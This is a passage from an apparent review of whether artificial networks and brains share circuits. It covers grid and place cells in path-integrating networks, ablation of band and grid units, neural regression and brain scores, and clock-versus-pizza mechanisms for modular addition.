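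Adding units may change the result in stages. Dorrell and colleagues found one module with few units and more modules with more units, and the 2026 comparison found place cells when units were plentiful. The two studies limit activity in different ways, so we don't know whether a single model would go through all three stages.

No model in the review reproduces all four grid-cell properties, and the missing one is a population of conjunctive cells, which represent heading and position together. In the models with several modules, velocity selects the weight matrix, so no unit has to combine the two. Standard recurrent networks receive velocity as an ordinary input and could in principle develop conjunctive cells, but they seem to integrate movement through units with striped maps instead.

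### Grid and place cells from sensory prediction

The models so far specify what a position code should be like, but the network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (May 2026) has no term for position. It learns to predict what a simulated animal will sense next from the animal's speed, its turning, and a partly masked version of what it senses now. The animal's senses are simulated as 1,024 signals that vary smoothly across the room, so nearby places produce similar signals.

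The network has 2,048 units, half of which receive the input directly. Its units obey Dale's law, and each unit's noise grows with its activity. After training, units with place-like maps appeared in both halves, and units with grid-like maps appeared mostly in the half without direct input. The grid-like units formed only one module. Their averaged autocorrelogram had six distinct peaks, which suggests that many of these units shared a spacing and orientation.

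The number of grid-like units varied widely between runs. Ten seeds produced an average of 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2, compared with 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units. The main run had 58 grid-like units, well above the ten-seed average. The researchers suggest that the grid score may exaggerate the variation because it excludes lattices that bend near the walls.

Removing Dale's law left almost no grid-like units, and no units passed the test when each had a learnable bias, a constant added to its input. The researchers argue that the lattice depends on inhibition from other units, and that a bias can hold activity down without this inhibition. Heavy masking of the sensory input also prevented periodic maps.

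The grids persisted without the motion signal, probably because the network could infer movement from changes in its sensory input. This complicates the claim that grid cells require path integration. The network still has to predict how its state changes as the animal moves, but it can do so without adding up velocities.

The paper also reports a sweep of 1,000 configurations in which the two cell types generally appear together. Each configuration had one seed, and the sweep used the looser grid-score threshold of 0.1. Its noise settings ran from 0 to 0.45, below the default of 0.8 for the other experiments, so the sweep provides little evidence of how stable the main result is.

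### Models compared by property

The table includes the networks trained on centre-surround targets for comparison.

| Model | Hexagonal lattice | Aligned module | Several modules | Conjunctive cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorscher and colleagues, encoding only | Yes | No | Only through the shape of the box | No |
| Sorscher and colleagues, with path integration | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pettersen and colleagues, encoding only | Yes | No | No | No |
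| Pettersen and colleagues, with path integration | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dorrell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* | In some units | Similar spacings; shifts not tested | No | Not reported |

### Robustness or a target known in advance

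Dorrell and Whittington regard the variety of losses as a sign of robustness, because researchers expressed the same three ideas in different ways and still obtained grid cells. But the losses are less independent than they look. The conformal loss and the DoG target both favour a ring of frequencies. The two models with several modules use the same nonlinear term and select the weight matrix by velocity, and Dorrell and Whittington helped to write the paper on one of them.

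Everyone who designed these losses already knew what grid cells looked like. Schaeffer and colleagues started with a list of the grid code's known mathematical advantages and looked for a small set that would produce it. Their success is evidence that the chosen constraints are enough, but much weaker evidence that evolution favoured grid cells for those reasons, because a different set of constraints might work as well. Removing terms from a successful loss can't rule out such alternatives, since it tests only whether that loss needs those terms.

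The link between path integration and alignment is more convincing because it holds for both centre-surround targets and the conformal loss, neither of which specifies an orientation.

Predictions about properties that nobody built into the loss are an even better test. Dorrell and colleagues calculated that neighbouring modules should differ in orientation by a small angle, about 4° in their main example and between 3° and 8° in general. In a rough comparison, recordings from 2012 were consistent with this prediction. Dorrell and Whittington report that recordings from 2025, made public after the prediction, also show small angles.

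The theory does worse in three dimensions. It predicts regular lattices, but recordings from flying bats and climbing rats show irregular fields. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that the animals' three-dimensional navigation is suboptimal. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if mismatches are explained this way. The sensory-prediction network matches the bat recordings more closely, with fields that are orderly over short distances but form no overall lattice. Its designers suspect that this happens because the simulated animal can't sample the whole volume evenly, which they could test by changing its flight paths.

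## Ablation: whether grid-like units do the work

The models so far explain why a hexagonal map might be a good code for position, but not what the units with such maps do in a trained network. They might update the network's position estimate, or they might only pass on an estimate computed by other units. Their rate maps would look the same in both cases, so experimenters use ablation. They remove or silence units and measure how much worse the network tracks position.

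### Toroidal units that look like bands

Schøyen and colleagues silenced two groups of units in the 4,096-unit networks of the standard experiment, using the silencing of random units as a baseline. One group had high grid scores. The other group, which they called toroidal cells, had joint activity that lay on a torus, and its units' maps shifted together when the simulated environment changed. Schøyen and colleagues concluded that the toroidal units were responsible for path integration and the grid-like units were not. As Dorrell and Whittington put it, such a network can path integrate without its grid cells.

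This was surprising because neuroscientists had treated the torus as a signature of a grid module. The toroidal units mostly had band-like maps, with activity in parallel stripes across the floor. Pettersen's group found that band-like units served the same function in recurrent networks they had trained to preserve distances, so the result does not depend on a place-cell target.

### Two one-dimensional integrators

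According to Dorrell and Whittington's summary, *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the stripes arise because the network splits the two-dimensional task into two one-dimensional ones. Each needs only a ring attractor, a circle of units around which a single bump of activity can move. Fruit flies keep track of their heading with a circuit of this kind.

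Let k₁ and k₂ be two wavevectors of equal length, pointing in different directions across the floor. The positions of the bumps on the two rings are the angles

φ₁ = k₁·x and φ₂ = k₂·x

where x is the animal's position and each angle starts again after a full turn. A step Δx adds k₁·Δx to the first angle and k₂·Δx to the second. Neither ring needs to know where the animal is or what the other ring is doing.

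Suppose that k₁ points east, k₂ points 60° north of east, and both have a wavelength of 0.78 m, as in the earlier worked example. A 0.39 m step east moves the first bump half a turn and the second a quarter of a turn. A 0.39 m step north doesn't move the first bump but moves the second by about 0.43 of a turn.

A unit on the first ring is active whenever φ₁ is close to its preferred angle. This happens along lines running north to south, so the unit's map consists of stripes 0.78 m apart. Two angles together specify a point on a torus, so a population of band-like units can pass the test for a torus even though none of them has a hexagonal map.

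Grid-like units are easy to make from these bands. A unit that is active only when both a first-ring unit and a second-ring unit are active will respond where their bands cross. Bands at 60° to each other cross at the points of a hexagonal lattice, here with a spacing of 0.90 m. The resulting fields are slightly elongated, but a third set of bands would make them round. The network can get the angle for this third set by subtraction (φ₂ − φ₁), without a third integrator.

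All grid-like units made this way inherit the same two directions, so they form a single module. This may be why adding path integration aligns the lattices in these networks. It does not explain why a network with working band units would also form grid-like ones. Dorrell and Whittington argue that the loss produces them, since both the centre-surround target and the distance-preserving loss favour hexagonal maps.

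### Tracing velocity through the network

Chu and colleagues worked out the order of processing in a trained network. They sorted units into types by their rate maps, pruned the connections between types to see which ones mattered, and studied the activity of each type as an attractor. Pruning connections can reveal more than removing units, because it removes only the signals between two types and leaves the units in place.

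They found a hierarchy in which velocity goes first to the band units, the band and grid units then carry out path integration together, and the grid units output the location. This is a larger role for the grid units than Schøyen's group found. Both findings could be true if the band units also have their own route to the output, because removing the grid units would then eliminate only one of two routes.

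In *Not so griddy* (2024), Redman, Acosta and colleagues used code from Sorscher's group to train five networks to track one simulated animal and five to track two animals at once. They ranked the recurrent units by grid score, by border score, and by a new band score, which is the highest correlation between a unit's map and any of a set of sinusoidal patterns. They removed the top 5% to 25% of each ranking and compared the decoding error with the error after ten random removals per network.

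The table gives the p-values for the grid and band rankings. A small value means that targeted removal did more damage than random removal.

| Units removed | Grid, one animal | Band, one animal | Grid, two animals | Band, two animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.00064 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.87 | 0.029 |
| 15% | 0.0020 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.98 | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.0000034 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.98 | 0.25 |
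| 25% | 0.013 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 | 0.82 |

The repeated p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ is the smallest this test can give when it compares five results with fifty. It means that removing the top band units did more damage in each of the five networks than any of the fifty random removals did. Removing the border units gave the same p-value at every level.

Redman and colleagues found that removing grid units also damaged the one-animal networks once the removals reached 10% of the layer, or about 410 units. This fits Chu's hierarchy better than it fits the claim that grid units play no part. But the p-values measure how consistent the damage was, not how large. The rankings also overlap, because many units with high band or border scores in these networks had some grid structure, so removing one type removed part of another.

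In the networks that tracked two animals, by contrast, removing the top grid units tended to do less damage than removing random ones (hence the p-values close to 1 in this one-sided test). These networks had weaker grids, and some of their highest-scoring maps looked more like honeycombs than like separate fields. Yet they could track a single animal to within 10 cm without further training, whereas the one-animal networks were off by about 1 m when they had to track two. The units that mattered most in the two-animal networks encoded the animals' positions relative to each other.

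### What ablation can miss

Redman and colleagues interpret the two-animal results as a sign that these networks spread the computation across many units. Such redundancy limits what a negative result can show. If two groups of units each hold a full estimate of position, silencing one has little effect, but silencing both severely impairs the network. An experimenter who silenced the groups only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Silencing them separately and then together would reveal the redundancy.

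Compensation is a separate problem, and it is worse in animals because a brain can rewire over days or weeks after the damage and an animal can switch to another strategy. A trained network with frozen weights cannot relearn, but experimenters sometimes add compensation by fitting a new decoder after the ablation, as Luo's group did after removing place-like units from image classifiers.

Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. Silencing units removes both the information they carry and input that other units normally receive. Suppose each remaining unit normally gets 40% of its input from the band units and 10% from an equally large random group. Silencing the band units might then push many of the remaining ReLU units below zero and shut them off. The network would then fail even if the lost input had carried no information about position.

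A better control holds the silenced units at their average activity, which removes the information they carry but keeps their usual level of input to the rest of the network. The random units should also match the targeted ones in activity and connection strength. Redman and colleagues matched only the number of units. They also describe setting all of a removed unit's weights to zero, but their formula covers only the recurrent weights. If their code follows the formula, a removed unit still receives velocity and still affects the output, which would add noise to the position estimate.

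The decoding error alone also doesn't show whether ablation broke the integrator or the readout. A broken readout should produce a large error from the first step of a walk, while a broken integrator should produce a small error that grows over the walk. Plotting the error against the number of steps after each type of ablation would help show whether grid units integrate velocity or only pass on the result.

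### The attractor circuit in the brain

In the leading model of how the brain tracks position, grid cells perform path integration. Attractor models of position are older than the discovery of grid cells, and one early version predicted cells with periodic firing maps, though on a square lattice. Burak and Fiete showed in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) that such a network could accurately estimate position from velocity and heading while its cells fired on a hexagonal lattice. Conjunctive cells update the position estimate by shifting a bump of activity among the grid cells, so without grid cells there would be no bump to shift.

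The most direct evidence for this wiring comes from Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*. They recorded from hundreds of cells at a time in 16 rats and compared spike times in about 1.4 million pairs of cells. If one cell consistently fired a few milliseconds before another, they counted the pair as probably connected. They found 188 probable connections from conjunctive to pure grid cells, among 49,091 possible pairs.

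For 85 connected pairs, Vollan and colleagues also measured the shift that the model predicts between the two cells' maps. The shift averaged 26% of the grid spacing. Its direction differed from the conjunctive cell's preferred direction by 0.4° on average, though individual pairs varied a lot (standard deviation 55°). Unconnected pairs did not show this alignment.

This is strong support for a circuit that shifts the grid cells' activity, because nobody designed the rats' wiring to fit the model. It is weaker support for path integration. Vollan and colleagues studied brief sweeps, in which the position encoded by the grid cells moved about 22 cm ahead of the animal and then reset, roughly eight times a second. The sweeps alternated between left and right and often pointed to places where the rat could not go. The same circuit may also update the animal's lasting estimate of its position,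 but the sweeps don't show that it does.

Another difficulty, as *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease* points out, is that conjunctive cells follow the direction of the head, while path integration needs the direction of movement. Animals often look one way while walking another. The review suggests that the alternating direction signal behind the sweeps might resolve this mismatch. But that signal swings to either side of the head's direction, so its average would still seem to follow the head.

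### How far the mouse experiments isolate grid cells

The closest thing to an ablation of grid cells is the receptor experiment mentioned at the start. Gil and colleagues (2018) removed NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, from the region around the entorhinal cortex in mice, and this impaired path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe the damage as specific to grid cells, but *Spatial memory deficits in Alzheimer's disease* describes it more broadly, as a loss of both spatial selectivity and grid periodicity in the principal cells of the medial entorhinal cortex.

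Other experiments are less selective. In *Path integration deficits are associated with phosphorylated tau accumulation*, researchers inhibited neurons throughout the entorhinal cortex, which impaired path integration in a maze but would have affected every cell type there. *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model* tested whether mice engineered to model Alzheimer's disease, which have disrupted grid cells, could find their way back to a refuge in complete darkness. Adult mice with the disease model first reached the wall at the refuge 29% of the time, compared with 57% for healthy adults. However, the disease model damages more than grid cells, and the researchers tested this behaviour in different mice from the ones whose grid cells they had recorded.

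There is good evidence that path integration depends on the entorhinal cortex, but the evidence that it depends on grid cells rests heavily on Gil's experiment. Even a perfectly selective version of that experiment wouldn't show that grid cells do the integration. In the trained networks that Chu and colleagues studied, grid units output the location. If the brain worked the same way, destroying its grid cells would make an animal get lost even though the integration happened somewhere else.

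### Band cells as the brain's integrator

Chu and colleagues propose that the brain works this way. In their circuit model, band cells form one-dimensional attractors, integrate velocity, and drive the grid cells downstream. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit whose team includes one of the model's authors, has a version with five modules. Each module has its own grid cells and two sets of band cells, one for the x direction and one for y. Place cells combine the output of all the modules. Stripes at right angles would cross in a square lattice, so a hexagonal lattice would depend on oblique stripes or on how the grid cells combine the stripes.

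It is uncertain whether the brain has enough band cells for this. Krupic, Burgess and O'Keefe reported cells with band-like firing in 2012, but *Learning place cells, grid cells and invariances with excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* notes a debate over whether some non-hexagonal periodic patterns arise because software treats several cells picked up by an electrode as one.

Stripes can also appear in an analysis even when there are no band cells. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* used the joint activity of grid cells recorded in mice to extract the two angles that specify a point on the torus. Each angle formed stripes when plotted across the floor. Evidence for the band-cell model therefore has to come from individual, well-isolated cells.

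The two accounts make different predictions about silencing. If band cells are the integrators, they should keep tracking the animal's movement after the grid cells are silenced, and silencing the band cells should make the grid cells drift. In the attractor model, silencing the grid cells destroys the estimate. For now the wiring favours the attractor model, because grid cells that only combined the output of band cells would have no obvious need for the shifted connections from conjunctive cells.

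### The same map with a different function

Strong universality requires networks and brains to share circuits as well as features. If grid cells integrate velocity in the brain but mainly encode the result in a trained network, the two share only a feature, and the strong claim fails for this pair even if their rate maps match closely. Olah and colleagues' warning about fur detectors and dog detectors applies here, since two units can respond to the same things and have different functions. Chu's proposal would preserve the strong claim, but neuroscientists would have to change what they believe about the brain.

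The networks may still resemble one another more closely than they resemble the brain. Band units were important in all five of Redman's one-animal networks and in the networks of Schøyen, Pettersen and Chu, which were trained differently. This is some evidence that standard recurrent networks share a circuit when they receive velocity as an ordinary input. The evidence doesn't extend to every network that path integrates, because *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes one without grid cells. The network's designers caution that this does not rule out a role for grid cells in animals.

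Weak universality is easier to defend, because a pair of rings and a sheet of grid cells both move activity around a torus in response to velocity. The networks and the brain could share that principle. But it doesn't specify where the integration happens, which is what an experimenter would most want to carry over from one system to the other. An experimenter who knew only that a new network used a torus could not tell whether to silence its band units or its grid units.

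## Predicting brain recordings from networks

Most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex are not grid cells, border cells or any other recognised type, so a comparison based on cell types leaves out most of its neurons. Neural regression includes every recorded cell. It tests whether a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units can predict each cell's activity.

### Fitting a network to recorded cells

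The researcher makes a rate map for every network unit and every recorded cell over the same floor. Let X be a table with one row for each bin of the floor and one column for each unit, and let y be the map of one recorded cell. The regression looks for weights w that bring Xw close to y. A network often has more units than there are bins to fit, so many sets of weights would fit perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by penalising large weights:

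minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher fits the weights on some of the bins and uses them to predict the cell's activity in the others. The correlation between predicted and actual activity in these held-out bins is the cell's score, and the network's score is usually the median over all cells.

Even a perfect model would score below 1 because recordings are noisy and animals differ. Researchers therefore run the same regression with another animal's cells in place of the network's units, and treat the result as a ceiling.

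### Path-integrating networks and mouse recordings

In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) applied this method to 620 cells from 12 mice foraging for cereal. They fitted each regression on a random 20% of the bins and tested it on the other 80%. Pairing each cell with the most similar cell in another mouse captured only about half of its variability. Weighted sums of the other mouse's cells predicted its activity much better, with a median correlation above 0.8. Cells with irregular maps were as predictable as grid cells, which suggests that their irregularity is not just noise.

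The team then tested networks with different recurrent designs, activation functions and readout targets. The best, a gated network with ReLU units and a place-cell target, captured nearly 100% of the variance that recordings from other mice could explain. It captured 90% when the team trained it in a larger arena than the mice had explored.

The controls make this result more impressive. For every architecture and training target, trained networks predicted the mouse cells better than untrained networks did. A model consisting mainly of grid-like maps fitted the population poorly. The simulated place cells used as the training target captured only about half of the explainable variance, much less than the network's recurrent units did.

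### High scores with few grid cells

Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that these networks predicted the activity of a mouse's cells almost as well as another mouse's cells did. In their 2022 sweep, networks of this kind had developed few grid cells and only one module, and the target that produced those grid cells did not resemble real place cells.

This is partly because the score is a median over all recorded cells, most of which are not grid cells. The best network predicted grid cells better than the grid-like model did, but its advantage was larger for the other cells. A network could even fail on every grid cell and still have a high median.

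The two groups also counted grid cells differently. Nayebi and colleagues used a grid-score threshold of 0.3, while Schaeffer's group used 0.8. In Nayebi's two best networks, 21–24% of the units in a layer passed the 0.3 threshold, and the best network's distribution of grid scores was statistically indistinguishable from that of the mice. But for most architectures, the untrained network matched the mouse distribution better than the trained one, so such a match is weak evidence that training produced the right cells.

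The choice of held-out bins may also have made the test easier. If a random 20% of bins are available for fitting, a test bin away from the walls has an 83% chance of touching at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁸, counting diagonal neighbours). Rate maps are smooth, so a regression can often predict a bin from those around it. Holding out a whole region of the floor would make such predictions harder.

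### Random maps as predictors

In a control experiment, Sorscher and colleagues used networks to predict the firing maps of 778 entorhinal cells in rats. They set the ceiling by predicting the same maps from other recorded cells. Their trained network nearly reached this ceiling. DeepMind's 2018 network did about as well, although its most grid-like units had grid scores no higher than those of filtered noise.

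The team then generated artificial cells with random maps that matched the recorded cells only in average activity at each place and in covariance, which describes how activity at one place varies with activity at another across the population. These maps predicted a rat's cells essentially as well as another animal's recordings did.

The mathematics of ridge regression helps to explain this. The best prediction for a new place x can be written without the weights:

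ŷ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + αI)⁻¹y, where K = XXᵀ

Each entry of K is the sum, over all units, of a unit's activity at one training place times its activity at another. The list k(x) contains the same sums for the new place and each training place, and I is the identity matrix. The units affect the prediction only through these sums, so rotating activation space, which replaces each unit with a mixture of units, could completely change each unit's map without changing the predictions.

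Random maps with the right mean and covariance have nearly the same sums as the recorded cells, if there are enough of them. Sorscher's group used a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, so the formula does not apply exactly to their experiment. It describes the mouse study more closely, because the best penalty for most cells there was essentially ridge.

Sorscher and colleagues concluded that irregular entorhinal maps probably contain little structure beyond these statistics, "at least by this prediction assay". But rats also share another kind of structure, the grid module, which independently generated random maps lack. The random maps still reached the ceiling, so the score cannot show whether a network has modules.

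### The dimensionality explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that some networks score higher because their activity has more dimensions, which gives the regression more varied maps to combine. Suppose the recorded maps vary equally along 100 independent directions. A network that covers 10 of these at random can capture 10% of the variance on average, and one that covers 50 can capture 50%, even if neither resembles the brain in any other way.

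To measure dimensionality, they used the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the units' activity. Each gives the variance along one principal component. Consider two networks with four components and a total variance of 10:

| Eigenvalues | Calculation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10² / 25 | 4 |
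| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 10² / 52 | 1.9 |

Both networks vary in four dimensions, but most of the second network's variance lies along one of them. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer count of eigenvalues".

Nayebi's analysis code was not public, so Schaeffer's group trained new networks with the same five architectures, using ReLU units and five seeds for each. Architectures with higher participation ratios had higher published scores. The group cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence. Five architectures are also very few for establishing a trend.

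### Vision and hearing

The largest test of the relation between a layer's dimensionality and how well it predicts brain recordings comes from vision. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured the dimensionality of 568 layers from image networks on 10,000 natural images. They then used each layer to predict 168 recordings of responses to 3,200 images in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. Layers with higher dimensionality predicted held-out responses better. The relation also held among layers at the same depth, and separately among untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks. Human brain scans gave a similar result, but recordings from macaque primary visual cortex did not.

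Elmoznino and Bonner warn that architecture can change dimensionality independently of learning, so researchers should compare only similar architectures. Their own study mostly used variants of one design. Schaeffer compared different architectures, which makes the result harder to interpret.

*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 networks with brain scans of 28 people listening to 165 short natural sounds. Most of the networks predicted the responses better than a standard model of the auditory cortex, but some did substantially worse. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this study, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the participation ratio, as it did in the mouse and macaque data.

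These results are correlations, and the two groups interpret them differently. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the regression rewards any rich set of features. Elmoznino and Bonner think high dimensionality may be useful to the brain. In their experiments, networks with more dimensions were better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 images each. They also found the correlation when they used representational similarity analysis, which compares how strongly two systems distinguish the same pairs of images. This method fits no weights, so the flexibility of regression can't be the whole explanation.

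### Whether the right model would win

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether common methods for comparing models with brain recordings, including linear regression, can identify the correct architecture. The correct model of the brain is unknown, so they replaced the recordings with activity from an artificial network whose architecture they knew. An earlier version of the study reports that success varied considerably and depended on the dataset and the scoring function, even when the correct model was among the candidates. Real brain studies are harder because none of the candidates is likely to be exactly right.

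*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why different models can have similar scores. It breaks down the prediction error by the network's eigenvalues and by how well its principal components align with the brain responses. Ridge regression fits components with large eigenvalues most easily. For a component with eigenvalue λ in K, the fit recovers a share λ/(λ + α) of the part of the recorded map that lies along that component.

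The two spectra from the table illustrate this if we treat them as eigenvalues of K and set α to 1. The network with equal eigenvalues recovers 71% of a map along any component. The uneven network recovers 88% along its first component and 50% along each of the others. If a cell's map lies entirely along the first component, the uneven network recovers more of it despite having fewer effective dimensions. If the map is spread equally over all four components, the uneven network recovers only 59% on average, less than the equal network's 71%.

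High dimensionality therefore helps most when the recorded cells are varied, as entorhinal cells are. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that this theory does not require the network and the brain to share a mechanism. Under the theory, a high score still requires the network's strong components to align with the recorded responses, so it is evidence of some similarity in how the two represent position.

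### Brain scores for language models

Researchers use the same method to compare language models with the brain activity of people reading or listening, and often call the result a brain score. Held-out data poses a similar problem here, because sentences from one passage share a topic and brain scans taken close together in time tend to resemble each other. If a random split divides a passage's sentences between the training and test sets, a regression can do well by learning the passage's average response.

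Hadidi and colleagues made the general objection in a March 2025 paper, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. They attribute these illusions to unreliable methods and overlooked confounds. *LITcoder* (2025), which introduces a software library for comparing these regressions, cites their work.

Other researchers have kept the method but added controls. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) estimates how much each earlier word contributed to a model's next-word prediction and compares these estimates with brain scans of people listening to three sets of spoken stories. It calculates how much variance in the scans the estimates explain beyond what the sound and the rate of words explain. It also reports scores relative to a ceiling based on how similar different listeners' responses were.

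*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) tests what training contributes by comparing five models trained on simple stories with 20 trained on computer code and three with random weights. On most of the benchmarks, the researchers kept all the text from one context together when they split the data. They also averaged each model's score over all twelve of its layers, so they could not pick the best layer after seeing the results. They attribute brain-like geometry to training on natural language rather than to abstract structure that a model could also learn from code. Three of the benchmark datasets have only five participants each.

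A stronger defence of brain scores would show that changing a model's score changes something else about the model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests this by training some models to predict brain responses worse and training comparison models to keep their brain alignment. It required both groups to be similarly good at modelling language, then tested them on more than 200 datasets of linguistic ability. This design can separate the effects of brain alignment from those of general language skill, which a comparison of existing models cannot do.

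### What a high score supports

A high score on held-out data is evidence that a network contains much of the information in the recorded cells, in a form a weighted sum can extract. If an untrained network with the same architecture scores lower, training probably contributed to the match. Nayebi's trained networks score high and outperform their untrained counterparts, which is evidence that training on a place-cell target makes a network's spatial code more like a mouse's.

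The score is much weaker evidence about mechanism. Nayebi's two best networks predicted the mouse cells about equally well but differed in which units mattered. In one network, silencing every unit with a grid score above 0.3 reduced accuracy slightly more than silencing the same number of other units. In the other, silencing the grid-like units reduced accuracy less, so at most one of the networks can match mice in this respect.

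Neural prediction scores for vision models have similar limits. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reported that models that accurately predict the responses of visual neurons vary greatly in how well they can generate images that control those neurons. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found that models' neural scores correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with how closely the models matched human behaviour.

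*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, a 2024 position paper from Schaeffer's group, describes the pursuit of high scores as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. One remedy is to restrict the map between network and brain. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) explains that one-to-one matching is too strict because individual animals differ, but a linear map may be too flexible to tell one mechanism from another. For grid cells, a useful map would have to predict one rat's recordings from another's while giving random maps a clearly lower score.

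## Small algorithmic tasks that can be fully reverse-engineered

Researchers using ablation and regression have not established how path-integrating networks compute position, partly because nobody knows in advance what the right mechanism looks like. For some simpler arithmetic tasks, researchers can list plausible mechanisms, and the networks are small enough that they can work out the calculation from the weights. Even so, they have disagreed about whether different networks learn the same mechanism.

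### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number n, as hours do on a clock. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. A network for this task receives two numbers, a and b, and gives every possible answer c a score called a logit. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

The numbers reach the network as arbitrary labels, with no indication of their order. Training assigns each label a list of values called an embedding. In many trained networks, pairs of directions in the embedding arrange the numbers around a circle:

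E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the frequency. For n = 7 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart, and for k = 2 they are 102.9° apart. A network usually learns a few frequencies, each with its own circle.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

A similar identity gives the sine. The network compares the result with the position of each possible answer c, so the logit for c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

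At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their sum is 411.4°, or 51.4° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The logits for 3 + 5 are:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

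With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding frequency 2 raises this margin to 1.60, because both waves peak at the correct answer but have their next-highest values at different wrong answers. Grid modules with different spacings resolve an ambiguous position in much the same way.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Nanda and colleagues had already described it in a transformer, a type of network with an attention layer. Attention weights each input by an amount that depends on the inputs, so it can multiply one input by another, as the clock requires. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with fixed attention weights, so the later layers receive only the sum of the two embeddings.

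These networks seemed to use a different method, called the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. In the example, the midpoints for 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 lie at 205.7°, and those for 0 + 1 and 2 + 6 lie on the opposite side of the centre, at 25.7°. Doubling either angle gives 51.4°, the position of 1. ReLU units can approximate this doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

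The pizza's logit has an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer's logit therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

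Midpoints near the centre are hard to read, but a second frequency can help. For example, the sum 2 + 6 has a weak signal at frequency 1 but a strong one at frequency 2.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the clock and pizza methods apart in networks trained on addition modulo 59. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct logit depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza method. Gradient symmetry is high when a small change to either number's embedding has the same effect on the logits. The pizza method has this symmetry because it uses only the sum of the embeddings, while the clock method generally lacks it.

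A typical network with fixed attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetry of 99%, compared with 0.85 and 33% for one with ordinary attention. When the researchers kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, while the clock formula explained 75%.

They then varied the strength of attention between these extremes and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may also use one method at some frequencies and the other at the rest.

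Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across modular-addition studies, but the regularity seems to depend on the range of networks researchers train.

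### Whether the two methods share a geometry

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They started from an earlier finding that a first-layer unit's input, before the ReLU, is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b:

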